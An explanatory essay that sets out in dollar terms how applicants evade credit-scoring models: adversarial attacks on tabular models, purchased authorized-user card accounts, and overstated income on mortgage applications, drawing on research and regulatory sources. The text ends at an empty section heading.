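# Manipulating Credit-Scoring Models: What Evasion Costs Applicants and Lenders

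## How a lender turns a default prediction into a decision, and what an applicant can change

Credit scoring uses statistical models to estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan. Applicants know more about their own finances and intentions than lenders do, so lenders use records of past borrowers to narrow the gap. In *Explaining Explainability*, Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025) describe older systems that relied on a small set of variables, such as income, employment history and repayment record. Lenders can now add bank transactions and the digital traces people leave when they use phones and websites.

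Some of this information comes from applicants, and much of the rest depends on what they do. An applicant who learns how a model uses its inputs may be able to change them without becoming more likely to repay. Researchers call this evasion when it leads to the approval of an application that would otherwise have been refused. Whether evasion is worth the applicant's effort, and how much it costs the lender, depends on the sums at stake in a single lending decision.

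### From an application to a predicted probability

A feature is one item of information about an applicant that the model uses. Turning an application into features is mostly clerical work. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, started with nearly 400,000 loans made through Lending Club, an American peer-to-peer platform. They coded the 36- or 60-month term as 0 or 1, numbered the platform's 35 risk grades from 1 to 35, and gave each loan purpose and each zip code its own yes/no column. They rescaled every continuous feature, such as income, to run from 0 to 1. They also dropped the date of issue, which a lender would not have when deciding. The outcome to predict was whether the borrower had repaid the loan in full or the lender had written it off as a loss ("charged it off").

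A model learns from such a table how features go together with default. Logistic regression, the simplest common choice, multiplies each feature x by a weight w, adds up the results with a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

PD = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))

The probability of default (PD) is the chance that a borrower fails to repay within a stated period. Neural networks and boosted trees (many small decision trees added together) also produce a PD, but their calculations are much harder to follow. The German scoring company Schufa uses logistic regression and boosted trees, according to Bauer and colleagues.

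Many lenders use a credit score, where higher means safer, instead of a probability of default (PD), where higher means riskier. In an invented example from Bauer and colleagues, Alice scores 720, compared with an average of 650. Her high income adds 30 points, her clean payment record adds 25, and her heavy use of her credit limit subtracts 5. Other features account for the remaining 20 points of the difference. With either measure, the lender needs a cutoff between approving and refusing applicants. It can also approve more applicants and charge the riskier ones a higher interest rate.

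### What a default costs, and where the lender breaks even

The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), from the body that sets international standards for banking supervision, gives the usual formula for expected loss:

Expected loss = PD × LGD × EAD

Exposure at default (EAD) is the amount owed when the borrower defaults. Loss given default (LGD) is the share of that amount the lender never recovers. Multiplying the probability of default (PD) by EAD and LGD gives a loan's expected loss, and adding these up gives the expected loss of the portfolio. The Basel Committee explains that banks treat expected loss as an ordinary cost of lending and cover it through the prices they charge and the provisions they set aside. They hold capital for the rarer years when losses run well above that level. When an applicant evades the scoring model, the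 lender sets the price and the provision using a PD that is too low.

Expected loss leaves out what the lender earns when things go well, so it cannot settle the cutoff alone. Let M be the lender's profit on a repaid loan, after funding and running costs, and let L be its loss on a defaulted one, which is LGD × EAD. Approving an applicant whose PD is p then brings an expected profit of

(1 − p) × M − p × L = M − p × (M + L)

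This is zero when p = M / (M + L), the break-even PD. Lending makes money on average below that PD and loses money above it. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) implies the same rule, since it models a firm that earns a fixed amount for each good borrower it accepts and loses another fixed amount for each bad one.

Take a $10,000 loan with an LGD of 60%, and suppose for simplicity that a borrower who defaults still owes the full amount. Then L is $6,000. Let M be $1,200. Break-even is 1,200 / 7,200, or 16.7%: the lender needs five repaid loans to pay for each default. Now suppose an applicant whose true PD is 30% changes some features, and the model puts the PD at 12%. The lender approves, and its expected profit looks like this:

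- At the predicted 12%: 0.88 × $1,200 − 0.12 × $6,000 = $336.
- At the true 30%: 0.70 × $1,200 − 0.30 × $6,000 = −$960.

Lending to this applicant leaves the lender $960 worse off on average than refusing, which cancels the expected profit from nearly three honest borrowers with a 12% chance of default. The expected loss on the loan is $1,800, which is $1,080 more than the $720 the lender estimated. The lender also overestimates the profit it will collect by $216, so its forecast is wrong by $1,296 in total. A study that reports only the rise in expected loss would attribute a $1,080 loss to this applicant, which is $120 more than the lender would have saved by refusing.

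Manipulation can also save an applicant money when the lender adjusts its price to the predicted risk. To break even, the lender has to earn $818 on a repaid loan at a PD of 12% and $2,571 at a PD of 30%. An applicant who would get the loan even at the higher price could therefore save about $1,750 by looking safer.

Some evaders do the lender no harm. Models can overestimate risk as well as underestimate it, so an applicant with a true PD of 10% may receive a prediction of 20% and be refused. If this applicant lowers the prediction to below the cutoff, the lender gains an expected profit of $480 that it would otherwise have missed. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh find that a lender that anticipates gaming leaves some room for manipulation by creditworthy applicants, because accepting them raises its profit. The number of evaders is therefore a poor guide to the lender's losses without their true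 PDs.

### Who controls which feature

A feature is manipulable if an applicant can change its reported value without changing their chance of repaying. How easily they can do so depends largely on where the value comes from.

Self-reported features, such as income, employment and the purpose of the loan, come from the application form. The only downside to changing one may be the risk of a check, which depends on whether the lender asks for documents. Niewzwaag and colleagues let their simulated applicants change annual income, the ratio of debt payments to income, the balance owed on revolving credit (mostly credit cards), the share of the credit limit in use, the loan purpose and the zip code. An applicant can change some of these by retyping an answer, but others normally take money to change. The study also treats income and the debt ratio as separate features, although a false income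 changes both.

Other features come from a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment records from lenders. Applicants cannot edit these records, but they can change what lenders report by paying down a card before the lender reports the balance, opening or closing accounts, or paying to become an authorized user on a stranger's credit card.

Behavioural features record what a person does outside borrowing, such as how often they use a phone or how money moves through their account. A single action may be easy to imitate, but keeping up a pattern for weeks is harder, and the applicant may not know which pattern would improve their score.

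Fixed features are those an applicant can't change in time to affect the lender's decision. Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, gives date of birth and the age of an account as examples. A model that used only fixed features would be nearly impossible to game, but it would lose much of the information that separates good borrowers from bad ones, such as income and current debts.

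Whether a model encourages real improvement depends as much on the easiest way to change a feature as on the feature itself. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) prove that a decision rule can encourage improvement even if it uses only features that have no effect on the outcome, provided the easiest way to change those features also changes a real cause of the outcome. For example, a model that favors applicants who use less of their credit limit could lead them to pay off debt, if that is the easiest way to lower their use. If it is easier to move the balance to a lender that does not report to the bureau, the model could lead them to hide the debt instead.

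### Evasion, improvement and fraud

Miller and colleagues use cause and effect to distinguish gaming, which changes only the prediction, from improvement, which also changes the true outcome. In their model, as in most of this literature, people choose the action with the largest benefit after subtracting its cost, so the designer of a decision rule has to ask whether gaming or improvement costs less.

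Research on strategic classification studies decision rules whose subjects see the rule and adjust to it. Early work treated every adjustment as gaming. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) belongs to newer work in which the same action can also raise a person's real chance of a good outcome. It assumes that people who change their features take on the same chance as people who already had those features. If that holds for the applicant scored at 12%, the lender earns $336, but if the change was pure gaming and the true PD is still 30%, the lender loses $960. The actual result can fall anywhere between. To break even, the lender needs the true PD to fall to 16.7%, so about three quarters of the apparent 18-point drop has to be real.

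The Open Risk Manual's *First Party Fraud* follows a European Banking Authority consultation in defining first-party fraud as fraud that people commit on their own account "with no intention of any repayment of the loss caused". Someone who does this may tell exactly the same lie about income as an evader who hopes to keep up the payments, but stands to gain something very different.

*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) defines attack cost as what the manipulation costs the applicant, gain as what a successful attack brings in, and utility as gain minus cost. A rational attacker goes ahead only if the utility reaches some minimum. As an invented example, suppose an applicant for a $10,000 loan could borrow the same amount elsewhere for $1,500 more in interest. Approval is then worth about $1,500 to someone who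 means to repay, so a manipulation that costs $2,000 isn't worthwhile, but someone who means to keep the money would still come out far ahead after paying for it.

| What the applicant does | True PD afterwards | What approval is worth to the applicant | Lender's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays down debt until 12% is accurate | 12% | About $1,500, plus cheaper credit later | +$336 |
| Changes features only, and means to repay | 30% | About $1,500, less the harm a default would do | −$960 |
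| Borrows with no intention of repaying | About 100% | Up to the $10,000 itself | −$6,000 |

The last figure is probably too favorable to the lender, since an LGD of 60% means recovering $4,000, and the lender is unlikely to get that much from people who planned to disappear. An applicant who puts $3,000 towards a card balance has less cash but also owes $3,000 less, whereas $3,000 spent on manipulation is gone. Genuine improvement also tends to raise a score more. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh collected estimates of 45 to 85 points for steps such as paying on time, and 7 to 45 points for manipulation.

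Lenders often cannot tell afterwards which of these they were dealing with. Experian's *The differences between first- and third-party frauds* calls the line between first-party fraud and regular credit risk "very fuzzy". Fraudsters who apply under their own names pass identity checks because they are who they claim to be. FICO's *First-Party Fraud* adds that the losses are often hidden in bad debt. This makes evasion hard to measure, because a default after a false statement could come from an evader who ran into financial trouble or from a person who never meant to pay.

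### How researchers build an attack on a model

Most laboratory studies use methods from image research to produce manipulated applications in bulk. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), classifies attacks on machine learning by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. Researchers use white-box attacks mainly to see how bad the worst case could be.

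With full access, the attacker can compute the gradient, which shows how steeply the model's error rises or falls as each feature changes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which uses it once:

x_new = x + ε × sign(gradient of the error at x)

The attack moves every feature up or down by the same amount ε, a limit called the attack budget, in whichever direction increases the model's error. For a future defaulter, that means lowering the predicted PD. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the method works because many small changes add up. In a logistic regression, the total inside the formula shifts by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, the largest shift possible within that limit.

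For the $10,000 loan, bringing a PD of 30% down to 12% means lowering that total by about 1.15, and getting just under the 16.7% cutoff means lowering it by about 0.76. If the applicant can change four features, each by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average absolute weight on those features has to be about 2.9 to reach 12% and about 1.9 to get under the cutoff. If the weights are smaller than that, this applicant can't get under the cutoff, even if the lender has no special defence.

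A neural network's output doesn't change linearly with its inputs, so a single straight step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time and moving the result back within the limit whenever it goes outside. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD on image models from many random starting points and kept reaching similar levels of error. They took this as evidence that other methods using only gradients would not find much larger errors. Niewzwaag and colleagues ran 40 steps of 0.01 with a limit of 0.1, and set the gradient to zero for every feature that an applicant could not change.

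Attacks also differ in their aim. A targeted attack tries to make the model predict a chosen outcome, here repayment, while an untargeted attack tries to cause any wrong prediction. For an applicant who would have repaid, the wrong prediction is default, which makes refusal more likely. Niewzwaag and colleagues used targeted attacks and Baviskar used untargeted ones, so part of the damage in Baviskar's study comes from changes that applicants have no reason to make.

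The size of the limit, ε, is a weak point in all such work on credit data. In images, a small ε means a change that people cannot see. Kireev and colleagues object that this standard has no clear meaning in a table of mixed features, and that cost is the real restraint on an attacker. Scaling adds to the problem. The highest income in the Lending Club file is about $8.7 million, so a step of 0.1 on the full range would be about $870,000. Niewzwaag and colleagues removed implausible values before scaling, but a step of 0.1 still has no fixed cost in dollars, and it can be trivial for one feature and absurdly large for another.

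Ordinary applicants do not have access to the lender's model. NIST reports that recent black-box methods often succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries, but that is still a great many loan applications for one person to fill in. An attacker can also train a substitute model and attack that, though the result may not carry over to the lender's model. Explanations of credit decisions are an easier source of information. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people are entitled to an intelligible account of how an automated credit score was produced. Bauer and colleagues report that a regional court in Bayreuth went further and ordered a credit bureau to disclose what a score would have been without each item of data. They expect financially literate borrowers to use such explanations to improve the visible variables while their risk stays the same. Real evasion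 may need little more than that. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing pages for which the evasive examples came from simple tricks such as cropping and blurring, without optimisation.

Adversarial training is the standard defence. The lender generates manipulated examples and trains the model on them with their correct labels, so a defaulter whose application has been made to look better is still labelled a defaulter. Mądry and colleagues define the goal as finding the model with the smallest error when every example has undergone the worst change within the limit. In practice, developers also include clean data. Niewzwaag and colleagues used 80% clean and 20% attacked examples. On images of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error rate under FGSM attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%.

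Their algebra for logistic regression also shows how training against the attack can reduce accuracy. The training works as a penalty on large weights. If the attacker can change only some features, the penalty falls on the weights of those features, and the model loses some of the genuine information they carry. Consistent with this, NIST lists lower accuracy on clean data as the usual drawback, along with the expense of generating attacks during training. A lender can decide whether to accept these drawbacks by comparing defences in dollars.

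Most studies report the damage and the repair as a change in AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose two defaulters have predicted PDs of 40% and 30%, and two repayers have 20% and 10%. The model ranks all four defaulter-repayer pairs correctly, so AUC is 1. If the second defaulter's predicted PD drops from 30% to 12%, the model ranks one pair incorrectly and AUC falls to 0.75.

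AUC, however, doesn't depend on the cutoff or the size of a loan. A defaulter whose predicted risk falls from 18% to 16% may pass nobody in the ranking, leaving AUC unchanged, but will get the loan because 16% is below the 16.7% cutoff. One whose predicted risk falls from 60% to 35% may pass several repayers, which lowers AUC, and still be refused.

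## Paying to be added to a stranger's credit card

In the United States, an applicant can buy a better-looking credit record from a broker, usually for between $300 and $2,000. The broker finds someone with an old, well-managed credit card to name the applicant as an authorized user, who may use the card but does not owe the charges. Lenders and regulators call this piggybacking. Economists at the Federal Reserve have estimated how far it can raise a score, so both its cost and its gain can be estimated in dollars.

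### How the account enters the record

*Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) explains how being added to a card changes a person's credit record. Card issuers generally report an account to the credit bureaus under the names of the cardholder and every authorized user. The bureaus then show the account's full history in each person's record, including the years before the authorized user joined. Someone who joins a 20-year-old card today can have a 20-year-old account in their record as soon as the issuer reports it.

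Suppose an applicant has one credit card, opened a year ago, with a limit of $1,000 and a balance of $800, so they are using 80% of their available credit. A stranger then adds them to a 20-year-old card with a $15,000 limit and almost no balance. The applicant's record now shows $16,000 of credit with 5% in use, and the oldest account is 20 years old. But the applicant still owes $800 and has the same income and habits, so they are no more likely to repay a loan.

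Scoring models traditionally gave these accounts the same weight as the applicant's own. That makes some sense in an ordinary arrangement, where the authorized user is often a spouse or a child. Avery and colleagues point out that this person may rely on the cardholder for money or even manage the household's finances. The account is then evidence about both of them. A buyer, by contrast, receives neither the card nor the account number, and needs the higher score only until a lender makes its decision. After a couple of months the cardholder removes the buyer, and the account generally disappears from the buyer's record, according to Experian's *Why You Should Avoid Buying Tradelines* ("tradeline" is the industry's word for an account in a credit record).

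### Why lenders can't easily ignore authorized users

One defence is to leave authorized-user accounts out of the score, but Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, is an obstacle. Women had complained to the Federal Reserve that they could not get credit because lenders reported joint accounts only in their husbands' names. The current text of *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, from the US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, requires a lender that considers credit history to also consider, when available, the history of accounts that the applicant and the applicant's spouse may both use.

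That duty covers only spouses, but credit records generally do not show which authorized users are married to the cardholder. Issuers have to report spouses who are authorized users, and the official commentary, which BankersOnline reproduces, lets them report all other authorized users in the same way. Issuers cannot solve the problem by accepting only spouses, because under CFPB commentary an issuer that lets cardholders add a spouse may not refuse someone who is not a spouse. A lender that ignores every authorized-user account will therefore ignore some that the law requires it to consider.

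Better records would help by letting a model treat spouses' accounts separately. But doing so might cause legal trouble, because Regulation B also requires lenders to evaluate married and unmarried applicants by the same standards.

### What one added account does to a score

Avery and colleagues started with about 300,000 randomly chosen records from the credit bureau TransUnion, dated June 2003 and updated in December 2004. Of these, 232,467 had enough information to score, and 35% of those had at least one authorized-user account. The economists had no access to a commercial scoring model, so they used one that Federal Reserve staff had built to imitate the industry's methods. It predicts whether a person will fall 90 or more days behind on an account over 18 months. Its scores are percentiles from 0 to 100, and one point equals roughly five points on the FICO scale, the most widely used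 in the United States.

They then added one imaginary account to every record and recalculated the scores. The account had been open since March 1987 and had a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no late payments. Its age and limit were better than those of about 90% of accounts. The average score rose by 6.9 points, equivalent to about 35 points on the FICO scale. The added account moved 28% of subprime borrowers (those in the lowest score band) and 35% of near-prime borrowers (the next band up) into a better band.

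The averages hide large differences between groups:

| Borrowers | Average rise, in FICO points | Subprime borrowers who moved up | Near-prime borrowers who moved up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | About 35 | 28% | 35% |
| Two or fewer accounts of their own | About 97 | 50% | 74% |
| Oldest account less than two years old | About 112 | 43% | 74% |
| No late payments in the past two years | About 35 | 66% | 44% |
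| Two or more late payments in the past two years | About 29 | 8% | 3% |

Being added to an old account raises scores most for people with little credit history and least for people with recent late payments. This affects the lender's losses, because someone with a low score and a short record may be quite a good risk but have too little history for the model to score accurately, whereas two recent late payments are real evidence of trouble. The applicants whom piggybacking helps most are therefore probably not the worst risks among those with low scores. Avery and colleagues could not check this because they simulated the purchases and could not identify real buyers in the data to see how many defaulted.

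The researchers chose an account that would give close to the largest possible gain in score, and many accounts for sale would do less. However, they cite a TransUnion paper reporting that brokers often used accounts with limits above $50,000. Scores fell for about 1% of people. The model has separate formulas for people with very few accounts, people with serious past problems and everyone else. The extra account could move someone with few accounts and a bad debt into the group with serious problems, where their record looked worse.

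The economists also measured what a lender would lose by ignoring authorized-user accounts. They rebuilt the model without them and compared the two versions using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap, at any score, between the share of bad borrowers and the share of good borrowers who score below that point. A higher value means the model separates the two groups better. Removing the accounts barely changed the overall KS, which fell from 57.1 to 57.0. It fell from 42.7 to 40.2 for people with two or fewer accounts of their own, but rose from 51.6 to 53.6 for people with three to five.

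The brokers appeared in 2007, several years after these records were made, so the comparison shows how useful authorized-user accounts were when almost all of them were genuine. It gives a fair estimate of the accuracy a lender loses by ignoring these accounts, but not of the damage purchased accounts do to a model that still counts authorized users.

### How FICO changed course

In June 2007 Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, announced that its next version, FICO 08, would exclude authorized-user accounts. It expected the new score to predict better even without them. That November Fitch Ratings, which assesses the risk of bonds, pointed to such accounts in the records of high-scoring mortgage borrowers who had defaulted. This is weak evidence on its own, because about a third of all scoreable records contained an authorized-user account.

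Banks objected to Fair Isaac's plan, and several told the company that they had relied on FICO scores to meet their legal duty to consider a spouse's credit, according to American Banker's *Authorized Users Return in a FICO Scoring Update*. In July 2008 the company reversed its decision. Fair Isaac (2008) estimated that more than 50 million Americans were legitimate authorized users, and said it had found a way to count their accounts while "materially reducing" the effect of tampering. It did not publish the method, but the new score gave authorized-user accounts less weight.

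FICO's simulations suggest that the brokers had oversold their product. In *FICO assists FTC in case against credit repair organization*, Duque-Ribeiro describes a trial in Tampa, Florida, in which RCA Credit Services defended its claim that piggybacking would lift customers' scores into the 700s. A FICO scientist testified that adding good accounts to low-scoring records rarely raised scores that high within a short time, and the court ruled against RCA. Similarly, in the Federal Reserve results, fewer than 1% of subprime borrowers moved up to the prime band.

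Experian reports that newer versions of FICO and its competitor VantageScore give authorized-user accounts less weight than an applicant's own. Mortgage lenders also check for these accounts outside the score. Fannie Mae, the government-backed company that buys mortgages from lenders, considers them in its automated system. If a person reviews the application instead, the account counts only if the cardholder is the applicant's spouse or co-borrower, or if the applicant can prove they have been making the payments for at least a year. A purchased account would fail that test, but credit scores include no comparable check of whether a relationship is real.

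### The price and the saving

Avery and colleagues reported prices of $1,000 to $2,000 per account in the early years of the trade, with cardholders earning about $200 a month for renting out an account. Experian now puts the price at roughly $300 to $2,000, depending on the account's age and credit limit. In March 2020 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against BoostMyScore, a Colorado company it accused of charging $325 to $4,000 and promising gains of 100 to 120 points within six weeks. Even under a model that gave the account full weight, only people with very new credit records gained that much on average in the Federal Reserve simulation.

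The gain in dollars depends on the loan. The rates used here are assumptions, because interest rates vary between lenders and over time. If moving up a score band lowers the rate on a three-year, $10,000 loan from 20% to 14%, the monthly payment falls from $372 to $342, and the borrower saves $1,075 in total. If it lowers the rate on a 30-year, $250,000 mortgage from 7.5% to 7%, the monthly payment falls from $1,748 to $1,663, and the borrower saves about $30,500 over the full term.

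An account may also fail to move the applicant into a better band. Dividing its price by the possible saving gives the chance of success at which the purchase breaks even:

| Loan | Interest saved if the purchase works | Chance of success needed at $300 | Chance of success needed at $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 over three years | $1,075 | 28% | Cannot break even |
| $250,000 mortgage, paid off after five years | About $6,300 | 5% | 32% |
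| $250,000 mortgage, kept for 30 years | About $30,500 | 1% | 7% |

On the small loan, even the cheapest account barely covers its cost at the 28% success rate that Avery and colleagues estimated for subprime borrowers. Near-prime borrowers with few accounts would have a 74% chance of success and an expected saving of about $800. But the cheapest accounts are unlikely to match the one in the simulation, and newer scores give them less weight.

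Purchased accounts are least likely to work for a mortgage, even though the mortgage looks like a bargain by comparison. In its complaint against BoostMyScore, the FTC stated that most mortgage underwriters disregard them, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Credit repair company settles FTC charges that it deceived consumers* (2020). Buying an account is not itself a crime, but Experian warns that using one to mislead a lender could count as bank fraud.

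If the borrower's risk has not changed, the lender's expected loss on the $10,000 loan stays about the same while the interest falls by $1,075. The lender is therefore worse off even if the borrower repays in full. If the lender would have refused the application without the purchased account, it also takes on the whole expected loss.

The number of people who do this is much less certain. SentiLink, which sells fraud detection to lenders, estimates in *Authorized user marketplaces* that about 600,000 accounts have been purchased so far, with an average of two per buyer. That implies around 300,000 buyers, who would have spent between $180 million and $1.2 billion at Experian's prices. Buying two accounts also doubles each buyer's cost, which makes the small loan an even worse deal.

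Fraudsters often buy authorized-user accounts to make synthetic identities look creditworthy, according to ProSight, a US banking association. A synthetic identity is an invented borrower, often built around a Social Security number stolen from a child or a dead person. The fraudster stands to gain much more than a borrower hoping for a lower rate. If the fraudster plans to keep the whole $10,000, a $2,000 account covers its cost when it raises the chance of approval by 20 percentage points. As with first-party fraud, the lender may record the loss as an ordinary bad debt, so estimates of total losses depend on how investigators decide which defaulted borrowers were invented. ProSight suggests checking income with the tax authorities when an account looks suspicious, because it has anecdotal evidence that people who abuse piggybacking are also more likely to overstate their income.

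### Piggybacking as a game

Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, use piggybacking as a real-world example of a game with two players. The company that develops the score moves first by choosing a prediction formula, f. The applicant moves second, after finding out how f responds to different features, and changes some of them. In the version that fits piggybacking, the applicant wants the best predicted chance of repaying after subtracting the cost of the changes. The developer wants the smallest prediction error after the applicant has moved:

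f* = the f that minimises the largest R_e(f), over all e in E*(f)

Here e is a set of changes an applicant could make, E*(f) contains the sets that suit the applicant best under formula f, and R_e(f) is the formula's prediction error after the applicant makes the changes in e. A formula that fits past data well can still have a high error by this measure, because the choice of formula changes the data it is later applied to.

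Finding f* is difficult, and the developer rarely knows exactly what applicants want or what their costs are. Kühne and colleagues therefore look for features whose relationship with the outcome stays the same whatever applicants do, such as the causes of repayment. If paying off debts makes a person a safer borrower, the prediction and the real risk change together. This only works for the causes themselves, because a false statement about debt changes the lender's information but not the debt.

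Using causes alone can waste information, so the researchers recommend a larger set called the stable blanket. It adds the effects of the outcome that applicants cannot change, directly or indirectly, and any other causes of those effects. The researchers prove that a formula based on the stable blanket does at least as well as one based only on causes when the applicant wants either to maximise the developer's error or to get the most favourable prediction after subtracting the cost of manipulation. If the applicant has a different aim, the formula based only on causes can do better.

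Kühne and colleagues do not work out a stable blanket for credit records, but their general advice points towards leaving out authorized-user accounts, because a purchased account changes the prediction without affecting repayment. FICO first planned to do this. A formula that uses a fixed, limited set of features is also easier to audit, which helps a lender that has to explain its refusals.

How well that advice suits credit scoring depends on how common manipulation is. The paper's strongest result is that no other formula has a smaller worst-case error, but this assumes that applicants can manipulate features heavily enough to remove the extra information those features carry. In the paper's simulations, a formula using every feature performed well while manipulation was weak, but its error rose sharply as manipulation grew stronger. The tests used simulated data and a laboratory light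 tunnel, not loans.

SentiLink's roughly 300,000 buyers amount to less than 1% of the 50 million legitimate authorized users that Fair Isaac counted in 2008. The figures come from different years and methods, but they suggest that most authorized-user accounts are still legitimate. FICO's compromise of giving these accounts less weight looks reasonable on those numbers, and it resembles the effect of adversarial training on a logistic regression. Neither Avery and colleagues nor Kühne and colleagues tested a reduced weight on credit data.

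However, the overall ratio may be misleading. People with few accounts of their own have the most to gain from buying, and only 11% of them were authorized users on anyone's card in the Federal Reserve data. Purchased accounts could therefore make up a much larger share in this group than overall. Dropping the feature also reduced accuracy much more in this group than overall, so a lender may have good reason to distrust these accounts for the same applicants about whom it has little other information.

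## Overstated income on loan applications and the losses that followed

The Federal Reserve economists who simulated purchased card accounts could not see how many real buyers defaulted. Researchers can use mortgage records from the 2000s to measure defaults after another kind of manipulation, false statements on the application. During the housing boom, American lenders approved many home loans with little or no check on what applicants told them. Economists have since compared those applications with tax, census and credit bureau records, and with borrowers' later missed payments.

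Brokers, who found customers for lenders, also had a reason to overstate applicants' income, because they were paid mainly for the number of loans they completed. Lenders sold many of the loans to investment banks, which pooled them and sold investors the right to the payments. After this process, called securitization, investors bear most of the loss from a default, rather than the lender that approved the application.

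### Estimating the exaggeration when nobody checked

*Liar's Loan?* (Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil, 2014) covers all 721,767 loans that one large US mortgage bank made between January 2004 and February 2008, and tracks payments until January 2009. About 70% were low-documentation loans, which the industry called "liar's loans" and which required little or no proof of income.

In these loans, low-documentation borrowers who reported higher incomes missed more payments, while among borrowers who had proved their income, those who earned more fell behind less often. A scoring model fitted to the low-documentation loans would therefore give lower scores to applicants who reported higher incomes.

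To estimate the exaggeration, the economists fitted an equation to 138,515 fully documented loans that predicts income from credit score, age, sex, ethnicity, local incomes, local unemployment and year. They applied it to the low-documentation borrowers and treated any income above the prediction as exaggeration. They left out the self-employed, who often choose these loans because their income is hard to prove. On average, borrowers reported 28.7% more than the equation predicted, or $1,830 a month. The median gap was 20%, or $753 a month.

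The method assumes that low-documentation borrowers did not really earn more than similar people who proved their income. That seems reasonable, since borrowers who could prove a high income would usually have gotten better terms by doing so. But the equation explained only 6.9% of the variation in income, so the gap between any one borrower's stated and predicted income mostly reflects ordinary differences between people. The average gap is much more reliable. The noise probably also hides some of the link between the gap and missed payments, because a person who really does earn more than predicted should be a safer borrower.

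The results depended on who brought in the loan. Correspondents were outside firms with a long-term relationship with the bank, while brokers took applications to many lenders. The last column shows how much delinquency (late payment) rose when the estimated exaggeration was one standard deviation larger.

| Who brought in the loan | Extra delinquency on low-documentation loans | Part explained by recorded features | Rise in delinquency with more exaggeration |
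|---|---|---|---|
| The bank itself | 4.8 points | 0.4 points | 1.0 point |
| Correspondents | 10.6 points | 0.9 points | 3.0 points |
| Brokers | 7.7 points | −0.4 points | 4.0 points |

The features that the bank recorded explain almost none of the extra delinquency among low-documentation borrowers. By those features, they looked about as safe as other borrowers, so a model using the same features would have given both groups much the same probability of default.

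The bank's prices did not make up the difference. It charged 0.24 percentage points more for a fixed-rate loan with low documentation, which Jiang and colleagues put at $46 a month on a loan of median size. After they controlled for the same recorded features, these loans were 9.4 percentage points more likely to become delinquent. Over five years, the extra $46 a month comes to $276,000 for every 100 loans. That would cover a loss of at most about $29,000 on each of the 9.4 extra delinquencies, and less once some of the borrowers stop paying.

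### Other ways to detect a false figure

Garmaise (2015), in *Borrower Misreporting and Loan Performance*, found that significantly more borrowers reported assets just above a round number, such as $100,000, than just below. If people reported honestly, the two groups should be about the same size. Borrowers who reported just above a round number were almost 25 percentage points more likely to become delinquent, when the average delinquency rate was 20%. Among applicants with unverified assets, the difference was more than 40 percentage points.

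When Garmaise added such cues to a risk model, it identified more future delinquencies but also misjudged some safe loans, because some applicants really do have $101,000. An applicant who knew about the rule could easily avoid it by writing a different number, so lenders might not be able to rely on the cue for long.

Mian and Sufi, in *Fraudulent Income Overstatement on Mortgage Applications During the Credit Expansion*, compared the growth in home buyers' income on mortgage applications with the growth in residents' income in tax records. Their data covered 3,014 zip codes, home to 35% of the US population. Between 2002 and 2005, buyers' stated incomes grew on average two percentage points a year faster than residents' incomes. The gap was widest where many people had low credit scores. In the zip codes with the most such people, buyers in 2005 reported 2.5 times the average income of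 residents, compared with 1.7 to 2 times in earlier years. By 2011 the usual pattern had returned.

Mian and Sufi found little sign that the gap came from richer people moving in, though other economists had taken the stated incomes at face value. People who moved to these areas had no better credit scores than those already there. Nationally, the real incomes of recent buyers fell between 2000 and 2005 according to a census survey, but rose by 3.7% a year according to mortgage applications. Mian and Sufi also cite Blackburn and Vermilyea, who matched buyers in a housing survey with their applications and estimated that incomes were overstated by an average of 15% to 20% in 2005 and 2006.

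Defaults rose steeply from 2005 to 2007 in the zip codes with the widest gaps. But wages there also grew more slowly for years afterwards, and weak wages lead to defaults even when no one has overstated their income. The neighborhood data are therefore good evidence that buyers' incomes were overstated, but much weaker evidence of the losses this caused.

In *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2013) checked individual loans using files that a credit bureau had matched with the data investors received. They looked for two false statements, neither about income: that the borrower would live in the house, when it was really an investment or a second home, and that the house had no second mortgage. More than 9% of the loans contained at least one of these.

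A loan counted as a default if the borrower fell 90 days behind within two years. The default rate for loans with a false statement about occupancy was 9.4 percentage points higher than for similar loans to people who lived in the house, an increase of more than 60%. For loans with a hidden second mortgage, the rate was 10.1 percentage points higher than for similar loans without one, an increase of about 70%.

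Griffin and Maturana (2016), in *Who facilitated misreporting in securitized loans?*, also counted inflated property valuations and found at least one of the three problems in about 48% of loans. Those loans were 51% more likely to become delinquent. Misreporting was about as common in fully documented loans as in low-documentation ones, which casts doubt on Jiang and colleagues' assumption that documented incomes are true. If lenders or borrowers inflated some of those incomes too, the average exaggeration was larger than 28.7%.

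### Who changed the figures

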